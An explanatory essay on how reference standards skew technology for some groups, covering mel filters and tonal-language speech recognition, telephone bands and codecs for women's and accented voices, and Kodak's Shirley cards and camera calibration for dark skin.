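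The language people grow up with seems to affect how finely they hear pitch. *Language experience predicts music processing in a half-million speakers of fifty-four languages* (Liu, Hilton and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to test this old idea, which had mostly rested on small samples. Science News reported in *Native language might shape musical ability* that native speakers of 19 tonal languages in that study recognised melodies better than speakers of 29 non-tonal ones, with an advantage about half as large as the gain from music lessons. *Tone Language Speakers and Musicians Share Enhanced Perceptual and Cognitive Abilities* found that Cantonese speakers outperformed English-speaking non-musicians on nearly every measure of pitch in laboratory tests.

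Tonal languages also differ from one another. *Language-to-music transfer effects depend on the tone language* compares Akan, a language of Ghana, with East Asian languages. It cites a study in which speakers of Dong, which has nine tones, discriminated pitch better than speakers of Mandarin, which has four. If Stevens had recruited Dong speakers, he might have measured finer steps. But a recogniser fitted to their hearing wouldn't necessarily recognise their speech better, because the features it needs to learn words from needn't match what anyone hears.

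### Seven front-ends and eleven languages

In *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) trained the same kind of model with different front-ends. The model was small, with about 5 million parameters, and they trained it with the same settings each time, for 30 passes through the data. The recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, with 2,000 test recordings per language. Five of the languages were tonal (Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese, Thai and Punjabi) and six were not (English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Dutch).

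The *constant-Q transform* (CQT) spaces its frequency bands like piano keys, twelve to the octave, and uses longer slices of audio for lower notes. LEAF and SincNet start with a set of filters and adjust them during training. The mel+PCEN front-end keeps the 40 mel filters but replaces the logarithm with a kind of automatic volume control for each band.

The table gives error rates in percent. The spacing follows from each scale's definition, assuming the mel, ERB and Bark filters cover 0 to 8,000 Hz.

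| Front-end | Filters | Spacing near 300 Hz | Tonal error | Non-tonal error | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 40 | 61 Hz | 31.2 | 18.7 | none |
| Mel+PCEN | 40 | 61 Hz | 28.9 | 18.2 | 4% |
| ERB | 32 | 58 Hz | 26.4 | 17.8 | 1% |
| Bark | 24 | 85–100 Hz | 27.2 | 18.1 | 1% |
| CQT | 84 | 18 Hz | 28.8 | 19.2 | 15% |
| SincNet | 64 | learned | 30.8 | 18.5 | 6% |
| LEAF | 64 | learned | 25.8 | 17.5 | 8% |

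Chauhan and Pundhir's headline result is a 12.5-point gap between the error rates for tonal languages (31.2 percent) and the others (18.7 percent), which LEAF cuts by 34 percent and ERB by 31 percent. The gap is hard to interpret because they scored the tonal languages by the share of characters the model got wrong and the others by the share of words. If a recogniser transcribes "water is cold" as "wader is cold", the error rate is 33 percent by words but only 9 percent by letters. Vietnamese and Punjabi use alphabetic scripts, so scoring them by the word would probably have made their errors look considerably worse. A Chinese character stands for a whole syllable, so it falls somewhere between a letter and a word. Measured in a single unit, the gap could well be larger than 12.5 points.

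Even if errors were measured in the same units for every language, a gap between languages would not show that the front-end caused it. Using equal numbers of test recordings doesn't equalise the training data, and Common Voice has far more English than Vietnamese or Punjabi. A model trained on less Vietnamese will make more mistakes in it whichever filters the front-end uses.

Comparisons within one language avoid both problems, since the unit and presumably the recordings stay the same. They are the best evidence in the paper:

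| Language | Tones | Mel | LEAF | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 6 | 35.2% | 26.9% | −23.6% |
| Thai | 5 | 33.1% | 25.4% | −23.3% |
| Cantonese | 6 | 34.0% | 26.5% | −22.1% |
| Mandarin | 4 | 28.4% | 22.8% | −19.7% |
| Punjabi | 3 | 30.5% | 24.8% | −18.7% |

In the six non-tonal languages, LEAF lowered the error by only 4.6 to 7.1 percent. English, for example, went from 15.2 to 14.5. All five tonal languages gained more than twice as much as any of the others, which is a striking pattern for a change in the front-end alone. (The figures for single languages don't quite fit the group figures. The five mel errors average 32.2, not 31.2, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

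### Why filter width is a poor explanation

Chauhan and Pundhir argue that mel filters are too coarse to distinguish tones well. They put the average filter spacing between 200 and 500 Hz at 77 Hz, which is rather more than the formula gives, and say the task needs a resolution of 3 to 5 Hz. They call this a 22-fold deficit. They then use the data-processing inequality to derive a minimum error from it, assuming that frequencies closer together than the filter spacing become indistinguishable.

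Overlapping filters can preserve pitch differences smaller than the distance between their centres. For example, a pure tone at 300 Hz falls between the filters centred on 252 and 312 Hz. The lower filter receives 20 percent of its energy and the upper one 80 percent. At 303 Hz, the split is 15 to 85. The 25-millisecond slice blurs this change without removing it, so a model can learn to infer the pitch from the balance between neighbouring filters, though noise makes this harder.

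Human hearing also shows that a wide filter doesn't by itself prevent fine discrimination. By the standard ERB formula, the ear's filters at 300 Hz are about 57 Hz wide, yet people can hear a change of roughly 1 percent, or 3 Hz, by Chauhan and Pundhir's own figure. By their arithmetic, human listeners would be almost as poorly suited to Vietnamese as the mel front-end. The comparison isn't exact, because the ear also uses the timing of nerve impulses, and a mel front-end discards the equivalent information.

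Resolving differences of 3 to 5 Hz in the strict sense would also take slices of 200 to 333 milliseconds, which is longer than many syllables. A recogniser doesn't need slices that long, because a spoken tone is a rise, a fall or a level stretch over many slices, and the model can follow the pitch from one slice to the next.

The results fit the theory badly. Near 300 Hz, ERB filters are 58 Hz apart and mel filters are 61 Hz apart, a difference of about 5 percent, but switching to ERB reduced the tonal error by 4.8 points. Bark filters are wider than mel filters there and still reduced it by 4 points. The CQT has by far the finest bands of the fixed designs, but it did worse than both ERB and Bark. Replacing only the logarithm and keeping the mel filters helped as much as switching to the CQT.

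The strongest point in favour of the theory is where LEAF's filters ended up after training on tonal languages. Of its 64 filters, 42 percent, or about 27, were between 80 and 500 Hz, compared with 23 percent of the mel front-end's 40, or about nine, by Chauhan and Pundhir's count. They also tested whether the features of two matching sounds resemble each other more than those of a third, different sound. LEAF raised the score for tones from 71.2 to 83.7 percent, where guessing gives 50, and the score for vowels only from 85.3 to 87.2. The improvement does seem to be mainly in pitch. But ERB reached 82.4 percent for tones with filters hardly narrower than mel's, so LEAF's extra low-frequency filters may not be the reason.

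Other differences between the front-ends could also matter, such as filter shape, output range, and how well the same learning rate suits each front-end. Having more filters that can be adjusted isn't enough, since SincNet had both advantages and barely improved on mel.

The paper lacks the most needed experiment, which is to test the same model with 80 mel filters, as in the first Whisper. If filter width is the problem, doubling the number of filters should remove much of it, at least down to the limit set by the slice. If the error stays near 31 percent, width isn't the main cause. The test would be worth running before developers follow Chauhan and Pundhir's advice to put ERB filters into production systems straight away. A recogniser trained on mel bands would have to be retrained for ERB ones, and recognisers with 80 or 128 filters may not have the problem that the paper measured with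 40.

The same paper makes a similar claim about music. With mel filters, the model scored 72.4 out of 100 on Western collections and 56.7 on Indian, Turkish and Arab-Andalusian ones. But the tasks were different. The Western collections have eight or ten genres to choose from, while the South Indian one has 227 ragas (melodic frameworks), so a lower score is unsurprising with any front-end. Comparing front-ends on the same task is again more useful. The CQT improved recognition of quarter-tones, intervals half the size of a piano's smallest step, from 67.4 to 84.2 percent, but hardly changed it for semitones. A logarithmic scale may well be better for music that uses quarter-tones, as the singing experiments suggest.

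A third set of recordings provides an unintended check. The mel model scored 71.2 percent at distinguishing scenes such as airports, parks and trams in northern European cities, and 76.8 percent in southern ones. No theory of Western hearing predicts that scenes in Helsinki should be harder to classify than scenes in Barcelona, so differences of several points can evidently arise from the recordings alone.

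### Differences between speakers of one language

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the programs got 35 percent of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary couldn't account for it. The researchers blamed the *acoustic models*, which identify the sounds a person made, and suggested that companies had trained them on too little speech by Black Americans.

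Chauhan and Pundhir cite this gap in their introduction and attribute such disparities to signal processing instead of biased training data. Koenecke and colleagues concluded the opposite. An acoustic model works from the front-end's output, so the test with identical phrases can't fully rule out the front-end as a cause. But neither group of speakers uses tone to distinguish words, and coarse low-frequency bands are unlikely to explain an error rate nearly twice as high. More varied training speech is the better first remedy here, even if new filters turn out to work better for Vietnamese.

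Newer models that take speech directly, without a separate recogniser, seem to perform more evenly across accents and voices in at least one test. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them spoken multiple-choice questions, including versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Mistral's Voxtral. The questions were in American, British and Indian English, two accents of Mandarin and two of Korean, each in a male and a female voice. Accent and gender made little difference. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80 and 82 percent correctly in every combination of English accent and voice. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering its score by up to 6.75 points.

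Language had the largest effect. The same model scored between 62 and 67 percent in Mandarin and between 61 and 64 percent in Korean. Both ranges are far below the English scores, and they are close to each other even though Mandarin is tonal and standard Korean isn't. If blurred tones were a large part of the problem, scores should have been lower in Mandarin than in Korean. More probably, these models' knowledge or reasoning is weaker in both languages, as it often is with written questions.

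The good result for accents may not carry over to real speakers. Wei and colleagues generated every voice with a Gemini text-to-speech model, which probably produces clearer speech than a person talking in a kitchen. A model can also often pick the right answer after mishearing a word or two. None of the voices spoke African American English, so the test can't show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found has closed. To find out, a developer would have to record the people concerned.

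## Telephone bandwidth and audio codecs

A telephone network or codec may remove part of a voice before a speech recogniser calculates any mel bands. Measurements mostly support the old complaint that telephone lines degrade women's voices more than men's. The evidence is much weaker for neural codecs, which now supply speech to language models.

### A band set by cost

Telephones traditionally carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and engineers reached those limits in stages. *Transmitted Frequency Range for Telephone Message Circuits* (1930) gives the range that the Bell System, the main American telephone company, was then aiming for in new circuits, about 250 to 2,750 Hz. A few years later Bell was designing systems that sent many calls down one line, each in its own slice of frequencies. Affel (1937) explains in *Transmitted Frequency Range for Circuits In Broad-Band Systems*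 why Bell made each slice 4,000 Hz wide. Slices of 3,000 Hz would have kept the old quality and fitted four calls in the space of three. But the wider slices made speech clearer and more natural, and on long coaxial cables they added only about 5 percent to the cost of a circuit. A call that crossed five such links still kept about 200 to 3,300 Hz.

In 1965 the *Lenkurt Demodulator*, an equipment maker's magazine, gave 300 to 3,400 Hz as the typical telephone range. Voran explains in *Listener Ratings of Speech Passbands* that the first digital systems kept this range because they had to work with existing phones. Their usual codec, G.711, stores each sample in 8 bits and takes 8,000 samples a second, which limits it to 4,000 Hz. G.711 is still widely used. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) report in *On the Language and Gender Biases* that one company, Infobip, handled about 4.3 billion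 calls with it in the second half of 2024.

### Which sounds and voices lose most

The telephone band keeps most of what distinguishes vowels but loses much of the hiss in consonants such as "s" and "f". In *Factors Governing the Intelligibility of Speech Sounds*, French and Steinberg (1947) divided the range from 250 to 7,000 Hz into twenty bands that contribute equally to recognising syllables. By their figures, about 23 percent of this contribution comes from above 3,400 Hz and 2 percent from below 300 Hz. In their tests, losing a quarter of the total lowered the share of nonsense syllables that listeners heard correctly only from 98 percent to about 90. In conversation, listeners can fill in much of what they miss from context.

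Bell's engineers knew by 1927 that the loss was unequal. In the Bell Laboratories Record that year, John Steinberg described a test in which twenty men and twenty women each read a hundred simple English words. Listeners understood about 10 percent fewer of the women's consonants than the men's. The hardest were "s" and "z", which were among the easiest when men said them. Steinberg estimated that a woman's voice needs frequencies up to 7,000 Hz to be as clear as a man's voice cut off at 5,000 Hz.

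That ratio, 1.4, allows a rough estimate of how much each group loses to the telephone band. French and Steinberg thought that separate curves for men and women would have about the same shape, with the women's at higher frequencies. If the women's bands are 1.4 times as high as the men's, and the published averages lie midway between them, the telephone removes about 21 percent of the total for men and 31 percent for women. These figures depend heavily on a single estimate from 1927, but the telephone almost certainly removes more for women than for men.

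Children are also at a disadvantage as listeners. *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies* cites experiments in which removing frequencies above 5,000 Hz made voiceless consonants, mainly "s", harder to recognise, especially for children. Telephones remove considerably more of the high frequencies than those experiments did.

### Do women's voices suffer more?

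ArtsJournal's *How Radio Technology Conspired Against Women's Voices* (2019), a summary of a New Yorker article, says that designers optimised everything from microphones to transmission for lower voices. Telephone designers seem to have neglected women's voices rather than deliberately favoured lower ones. French and Steinberg tested about equal numbers of men and women, and Affel weighed cost against clarity without mentioning women's voices.

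In the largest recent comparison, Altwlkany and colleagues ran recordings of 630 Americans speaking English through several codecs. They scored the results with ViSQOL, a program that compares a sound before and after coding and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. Men's voices scored higher than women's with every codec. The table gives the gap between the average scores in standard deviations.

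| Codec | Kilobits per second | Gap in favour of men |
|---|---|---|
| G.711 (μ-law version) | 64 | 1.24 |
| G.729A, an older telephone codec | 8 | 1.06 |
| Opus, common in internet calls | 8 | 0.87 |
| Opus | 12 | 0.61 |
| Opus | 24 | 0.23 |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 24 | 0.37 |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.18 |

A gap of 1.24 puts the average woman's score below those of roughly nine men in ten. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the telephone codecs' rules fit men's speech better. That is unlikely for G.711, which only rounds each sample and has no model of speech. The missing high frequencies are a likelier cause. Opus fits this explanation because it normally keeps a wider band at higher rates. Scoring the same recordings with everything above 3,400 Hz removed and no codec applied would test this.

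The results are less consistent when people judge the voices. *Women, Be Aware that Your Vocal Charisma can Dwindle in Remote Meetings* (Siegert and Niebuhr, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Gallardo in which the telephone band affected men's voices more than women's overall. It made men sound more childish and less sympathetic, and women more submissive and less competent.

In Siegert and Niebuhr's experiment, 21 listeners rated the charisma of German actors' speech before and after coding. Averaged over four codecs, the ratings fell by 20 percent for women and 6.5 percent for men. But the experiment used only two actors of each sex, and some results are odd. Opus, which had the highest data rate of the four, lowered the women's ratings by 23 percent and raised the men's by 9 percent. One unusual voice could produce a result like that, so the experiment is weak evidence about women in general.

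Directly measuring how coding changes women's "s" sounds would help more. In *Spectral implications of codec compression on voiceless fricatives*, Christensen measured these consonants after AMR, MP3 and Opus coding, but only in recordings of 30 men.

### What a typical listener can't hear

MP3 uses *perceptual coding*, which discards sounds that a typical listener wouldn't notice. A loud tone hides, or *masks*, quieter sounds close to it in frequency. The encoder splits each short stretch of sound into frequency bands and uses a model of hearing to estimate how much noise each band can contain before the noise becomes audible. It then stores each band as coarsely as that limit allows.

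Each bit removed from a stored number raises the rounding noise by about 6 decibels. Suppose the sound in one band is at 60 decibels and the model's limit for noise is 42. The noise must stay at least 18 decibels below the sound, so three bits per number are enough, compared with the 16 on a compact disc.

Karlheinz Brandenburg, one of MP3's designers, refined it using Suzanne Vega's "Tom's Diner", a demanding test because the song is sung unaccompanied and there is little other sound to mask compression noise. The developers also relied on trained listeners, who notice flaws that most people miss. These tests probably protected ordinary listeners fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of how MP3 sounds to people whose hearing differs from the model of hearing it uses. For example, a hearing aid that amplifies high frequencies could make audible some noise that the model treats as inaudible.

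A speech recogniser also differs from the model listener, because it might use a faint cue that people can't hear and that the encoder has removed.

### Listening tests

Telephone codecs normally have to pass a listening test. In the usual method, P.800 from the International Telecommunication Union, people hear short recordings and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is the *mean opinion score*. Each codec's test plan specifies the languages and the talkers, usually equal numbers of men and women. Listeners generally judge their own language, so the languages tested depend on which countries' laboratories take part.

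A codec test with equal numbers of men and women can still hide a difference in quality between them. If four men average 4.3 and four women average 3.7, the codec's overall score is 4.0, the same as if all eight talkers had scored 4.0. Small panels also leave little room for accents, children or speech disorders. Voran's experiment, which compared 19 frequency ranges, used eight talkers and 28 listeners. That is enough to rank frequency ranges for an average voice, but two talkers with a particular accent would be too few to draw many conclusions about that accent.

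### How neural codecs turn sound into tokens

A *neural codec* learns from recordings which details of a sound to keep. *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. An *encoder* turns each short stretch of sound, or frame, into a list of numbers. A *codebook* holds a fixed set of such lists, and the codec stores only the position of the list closest to the encoder's. A *decoder* rebuilds the sound from the stored positions. A language model can read and write these positions as tokens, as Apertus 1.5 does with speech.

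Many codecs use several codebooks in a row. The first gives a rough match, the second encodes the error that remains, and so on. The data rate follows directly:

$$\text{bits per second} = \text{frames per second} \times \text{codebooks} \times \log_2(\text{entries per codebook}).$$

EnCodec produces 75 frames a second. Each of its codebooks has 1,024 entries, so each code takes 10 bits and eight codebooks use 6,000 bits a second. FocalCodec at 50 frames a second and 650 bits a second stores 13 bits per frame, which corresponds to one codebook of 8,192 entries. The WavTokenizer setting that turns 600 samples into one of 4,096 codes produces 40 codes a second at 12 bits each, or 480 bits a second, while a G.711 telephone call uses 133 times as many.

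With so few bits, the training recordings matter a great deal because they determine which sounds get their own entries. According to Altwlkany and colleagues, two widely used codecs, EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), were both trained on speech from Common Voice and clean speech from the DNS Challenge, a noise-removal competition. DAC was also trained on DAPS and VCTK, two collections of English speech.

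### Languages the codec never heard

Altwlkany and colleagues compared 17 languages by encoding about 170,000 recordings from VoxForge, a collection of volunteers' speech. EnCodec's average ViSQOL score at 12 kilobits a second was 3.14 for Dutch and 3.46 for Spanish, and Romance languages generally scored higher than Germanic ones. The team attributes the differences to too little language variety in the training recordings.

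English doesn't fit that explanation. It was well represented in EnCodec's training speech but scored 3.28, below Greek (3.42) and Turkish (3.39). Differences in volunteers' microphones and rooms could produce much of the pattern if they vary by language. Opus, which doesn't learn its speech coding from recordings as EnCodec does, also scored lower for Dutch than for Spanish, though its gap between the two language families was smaller.

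Wang and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by training the same codec several times on different recordings. They then used Whisper to transcribe Spanish and German speech reconstructed by the codec. The English-only version had not been trained on either language, but its word error rates were 1.9 percent in Spanish and 4.7 percent in German, compared with 2.3 and 6.2 percent for a version trained on eight languages. The English-only version also did better on most measures of sound quality.

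A codec can reproduce speech in a language it wasn't trained on, at least when that language is European and one person reads it clearly. The versions had different amounts of training speech, which may have affected the comparison. *FuseCodec* (2025) also reports good reconstruction in seven languages absent from its training data, but all seven are European. Neither result is much evidence of how well codecs handle tonal languages such as Vietnamese or Yoruba.

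### African-accented conversation

In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested seven neural codecs on conversations in African-accented English. Whisper got 17.3 percent of the words wrong in the original recordings and 28 to 76 percent after coding.

| Codec and setting | Word error |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 17.3% |
| DAC, 24 kilobits per second | 29.2% |
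| DAC, 8 kilobits per second | 29.7% |
| EnCodec, 3 kilobits per second | 37.3% |
| FocalCodec, 50 frames per second | 34.9% |
| WavTokenizer, 600 samples per code | 68.5% |
| SemantiCodec, 0.31 kilobits per second | 76.2% |

The WavTokenizer setting has the same 600-sample step as the one in Apertus 1.5, but may not be the same trained version. A language model trained directly on the codes might also perform better than Whisper, which receives only the reconstructed audio. Still, a 68.5 percent error rate is a good reason for developers who use such a codec to test it on accented conversation.

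Predicted sound quality would not have revealed the problem. NISQA, a program that estimates listeners' ratings without comparing the audio to the original, ranked this WavTokenizer setting first for quality on these conversations, although it came 28th by word error. Errors in the rebuilt voice's pitch predicted recognition errors much better. The setting also altered speakers' voices enough that a voice-verification program had an error rate of about 16 percent, compared with zero for DAC.

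The smaller losses are harder to interpret. Tripling DAC's data rate hardly changed the error rate, which suggests that something other than compression accounts for part of the 12-point rise. In a second test with the same recogniser and the same number of recordings, Okocha and Grant report an error rate of 21.2 percent for DAC at 8 kilobits a second. If that figure is right, the codec raises the error rate by only about four points.

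In that second test, most of the loss was reversible. Okocha and Grant adjusted about 1 percent of DAC's parameters using roughly 35 hours of African-accented speech, and Whisper's error fell from 21.2 to 17.8 percent, close to its error on uncoded sound. Evidently the codec had enough capacity for the information but had been using its bits for something else. A codec at 480 bits a second has much less capacity, so the same remedy may not work as well.

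The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether African speakers lose more than others. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) reports errors of only 2 to 6 percent for three codecs below 1 kilobit a second, in a comparison based mainly on English audiobooks. But those codecs were different, and conversation is harder for any recogniser than carefully read audiobooks.

### Speech disorders and the missing experiment

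The evidence is thinner still for people with *dysarthria*, speech that is slurred or weak because of poor muscle control. *Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) says nobody had previously studied discrete tokens on such speech. According to *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), tokens consistently do worse than the continuous features they replace. Those tokens come from speech-recognition models, not from codecs that rebuild sound. Tokens also do worse on other tasks, so it is still unknown whether they widen the gap between dysarthric speakers and everyone else.

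Researchers have studied age and dialect slightly more. Altwlkany and colleagues found no meaningful difference by age, race or American dialect region with any codec they tested, but they used only short English sentences and scored them with software.

A better experiment would start with full-range recordings of the same sentences by men, women and children, in several accents, and by people with and without dysarthria. It would also include matching sentences in tonal and non-tonal languages. Researchers would transcribe the originals, copies cut to the telephone band, and copies from each codec at the same data rate. The effect of coding on each group is the error rate on the coded copies minus the error rate on the originals. If errors rise from 10 to 13 percent in one group and from 20 to 23 percent in another, the codec has added three points to each, and the 10-point gap between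 the groups has some other cause.

Some of the transcribers should be people. *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026) warns that even when a program judges a trait the same way before and after coding, people may not still hear the same trait. If coding did degrade one group's speech more than others', retraining the codec on the same number of hours, but with more of that group's speech, would show whether the original training recordings caused the difference.

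## How cameras are calibrated for skin

A phone's image signal processor sets the brightness and colour of a face using rules that its makers tuned on typical scenes and on pictures they liked. In the film era, photo laboratories calibrated their printing machines with a photograph of a light-skinned woman. Dark skin reflects less light than light skin, but a camera's settings determine how much light it collects and how much detail remains in the finished picture.

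### The Shirley card

Colour film recorded a scene as a negative, and a machine then shone light through the negative onto paper to make a print. By changing the machine's settings, a technician could make the same negative come out lighter, darker, redder or bluer. Laboratories therefore needed a picture whose correct appearance they knew, so that they could set the machine by it.

Kodak sold almost all the colour film used in the United States and also printed the pictures, until a 1954 settlement with the government separated the two businesses. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, describes what followed in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014). Kodak designed a small printer, the S5, for independent laboratories, and sent each buyer negatives to process along with its own prints of the same pictures. The technician adjusted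 the machine until the laboratory's print matched Kodak's. A studio model named Shirley Page posed for the first of these reference cards, and technicians called later ones "the Shirley" too, whoever the model was. For decades the models were all white, and Kodak often labelled the cards "normal".

The card became widely known through the Canadian media scholar Lorna Roth. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), she argues that colour film and digital cameras had a built-in bias towards light skin, and that photographers had to work around it. Roth returned to the subject in Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), which dates the first Shirley to the 1940s. DeMoulin's account implies the mid-1950s, which is probably the better date for the printer kit because he was in charge of the printer that the card came with.

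Technicians could always depart from the card, so its light-skinned reference did the most harm where nobody had time to correct it. *Darkroom Material* describes how Cho's father corrected colour by hand for a living in Alberta, and spent most evenings doing the same for a relative's portrait studio. But one-hour laboratories put hundreds of rolls a day through their machines, and according to 99% Invisible's radio documentary *Shirley Cards*, most of these laboratories didn't adjust the settings for individual customers.

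### Film and exposure

The card affected only the printing. A photograph could already have gone wrong in the camera, because film can record only a limited range of brightness.

The photographer Ibarionex Perello told 99% Invisible about picture day at a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s. The photographer probably took one light reading and kept the same setting for every child. The lighter-skinned children looked like themselves in the pictures, but the darker-skinned children's features were lost in shadow. Roth describes similar complaints from parents in the 1950s in Rochester, New York, Kodak's home city. Photographers there could get good results with one child at a time, but in group portraits the darker faces lost their features and the lighter ones were overexposed. A different Shirley card couldn't have fixed those pictures, because a printer can't restore detail that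 the negative never recorded.

Roth also claims, in a passage quoted in *Color Bias in Photographic Film* (2014), that Kodak could have designed its film chemistry "with more sensitivity to the continuum of yellow, brown and reddish skin tones" if it had recognised the need.

Some photographers doubt this. Readers of Mueller's article *History Of How Film & Camera Tech Evolved* objected that Kodak had always wanted film with a wider range, and that colour negatives tolerate overexposure far better than underexposure. In that case, dark skin would have been the first to photograph badly even if nobody had intended it. That is a reasonable explanation of how the problem began, but it doesn't explain why Kodak took so long to fix it, which depended on whose complaints the company thought worth the expense.

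### Chocolate and dark wood

According to Roth, complaints from advertisers prompted Kodak to act. During the 1960s and 1970s, a chocolate company objected that its dark, bittersweet and milk chocolates looked alike in photographs, and furniture makers said the same of their woods and stains. In a remark that Roth reads out on 99% Invisible, Earl Kage, who managed Kodak's research studios, said that as far as he knew, "it was never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious problem".

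Kodak later released two improved films. Vericolor III, from the early 1980s, was made for wedding photographers, who had to capture white dresses and black suits in one picture. A Kodak manager said that Gold Max, a consumer film from the 1990s, could photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was a discreet way of saying that the film photographed dark skin well.

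The chocolate story comes from interviews that the executives gave decades after the events, as TIME notes. A Kodak advertisement in Business Screen Magazine (1967) says Kage test-shoots experimental films, so he was at least well placed to know. But the new films came years after the first complaints, and Kodak aimed one of them at weddings, so chocolate and furniture may have been only two reasons among several. Roth mentions another, Kodak's wish to compete with Fuji in Japan. Kodak's internal memos or the measured sensitivity of its films would be better evidence than the interviews.

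The cards themselves show the light-skinned models and the word "normal". In 1996 and 1997, Kodak produced cards showing a Black woman, an Asian woman and a white woman together. Roth points out that all three had rather pale complexions, and that the cards were slow to circulate, probably because laboratories were used to the old ones.

Although the card showed a white woman, Kodak also tested its film on people of color, according to two people who worked there. Jim Lyon, who joined the company in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in tests and that the practice caught on quickly. In Brown's forum thread *Kodak's Shirley*, a former Kodak engineer remembers test pictures of a freckled redhead, a brunette, an African American woman and Asian subjects. Both accounts are recollections, and the engineer gives no date.

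### Exposure and the average scene

Digital cameras no longer use the card, but their makers still need some idea of what a normal picture looks like. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the camera's steps in order. The camera first sets the exposure, which is how much light it collects and how strongly it amplifies the signal. Photographers measure exposure in *stops*, and each stop doubles or halves the light.

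The simplest meter averages the brightness of the whole scene and sets the exposure so that the average comes out mid-grey. By convention, mid-grey is the tone of a surface that reflects about 18 percent of the light falling on it. This step therefore assumes that a normal scene reflects about as much light, on average, as a plain grey card.

Take two people in the same light, one whose skin reflects 35 percent of it and one whose skin reflects 9 percent. (These are illustrative figures, and real skin reflects different amounts of red, green and blue.) The first face sends the camera 3.9 times as much light, or about two stops more. Most pictures use the sRGB standard, which stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255. If *L* is a surface's brightness as a fraction of full white, its stored value is

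$$V = 255\,(1.055\,L^{1/2.4} - 0.055)$$

for all but the darkest tones. With an exposure that puts a perfectly white surface at 255, the lighter face lands near 160 and the darker one near 85.

If they stand in front of a window that doubles the average brightness of the scene, a simple meter halves the exposure, a change of one stop. The table also shows how many sRGB steps separate two patches of the same face when one is 10 percent dimmer than the other, as the side of a nose might be.

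| | Lighter face (35%) | Darker face (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal exposure | 160 | 85 |
| One stop less | 116 | 60 |
| Steps for a 10% difference, normal exposure | 7 | 4 |
| Steps for a 10% difference, one stop less | 6 | 3 |

The lighter face loses more in sRGB values, 44 compared with 25, but it is still close to mid-grey, where viewers can see its features easily. The darker face falls into the shadows, with only three steps to show the side of the nose, and a viewer may not notice them on a dim screen or in a sunny street.

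Many cameras avoid this by finding the face and metering on it, but that creates another problem. If the software brought every face to mid-grey, both of these people would come out at 118, with the lighter face about a stop too dark and the darker face about a stop too light. The software therefore needs a separate target for each face, and it can't determine that target from brightness alone, because a 9 percent face in strong light sends the camera as much light as a 35 percent face in light a quarter as strong. It has to estimate how reflective the face is from the rest of the scene, and if its developers trained it on photographs, that estimate depends on the people in them.

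### White balance

Candlelight is much redder than daylight, but a sheet of paper looks white in both because human vision adapts. Cameras imitate this by estimating the colour of the light and dividing each colour channel by the estimate.

One of the oldest ways to make the estimate is the *grey-world rule*, under which the colours of a typical scene average out to grey. Let *x* with the subscripts *c* and *i* be the value of channel *c* (red, green or blue) at pixel *i*, and let *N* be the number of pixels. The camera calculates each channel's average and scales it to match the green one:

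$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{c,i}, \qquad x'_{c,i} = \frac{\mu_G}{\mu_c}\,x_{c,i}.$$

The rule fails when one colour fills much of the picture, as skin does in a close portrait. Suppose a lighter-skinned face fills half the frame and a wall that reflects 20 percent of every colour fills the other half. The light is neutral, so no correction is needed. The face reflects 46 percent of red light, 33 percent of green and 25 percent of blue, so the averages across the frame are 33, 26.5 and 22.5 percent. The rule removes the extra red as if it came from the light, which lowers the face's red relative to its blue by 32 percent and turns the wall bluish.

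With the darker face, at 14, 8 and 5 percent, the averages are 17, 14 and 12.5, and red falls by 26 percent relative to blue. The error is smaller for darker skin in this example because a darker face contributes less to the average. The grey-world rule makes both faces look less warm than they are, and it isn't obviously biased towards light skin.

Manufacturers now use more elaborate methods, many of them trained on photographs in which the colour of the light is known. These photographs replace the imaginary grey scene as the reference. Methods trained this way can handle portraits much better, provided that the photographs include faces like the one in front of the camera.

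### Colour and regional taste

The colour filters on a sensor don't match the sensitivity of the human eye, so the camera has to convert its readings into standard colours. No simple conversion is exact for every surface, so engineers commonly choose one that works well on a chart of coloured squares. The best-known chart, the ColorChecker, has 24 squares, including one for dark skin and one for light skin. A conversion that reproduces both squares well may still be slightly off for the many skin colours not on the chart.

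The maker then alters the colours deliberately. Delbracio and colleagues describe a large table that replaces each colour with a more attractive one, and say that some cameras apply extra changes to skin. A group of "golden eye" experts often sets up the table by looking at pictures and adjusting the values to suit the brand, which can take a long time. These experts and the faces in their test pictures are the reference population for this step.

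Makers may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions. According to Delbracio and colleagues, cameras sold in Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid pictures than those sold in Europe and North America. The Chinese phone maker Tecno, which has many customers in Africa, tunes its cameras for each market. Domus' *How Tecno built cameras that accurately capture darker skin tones* (2026) reports that Tecno's teams test hundreds of lighting situations in each market, and that in 2025 the company opened an automated laboratory in Chongqing with the testing company DxOMark.

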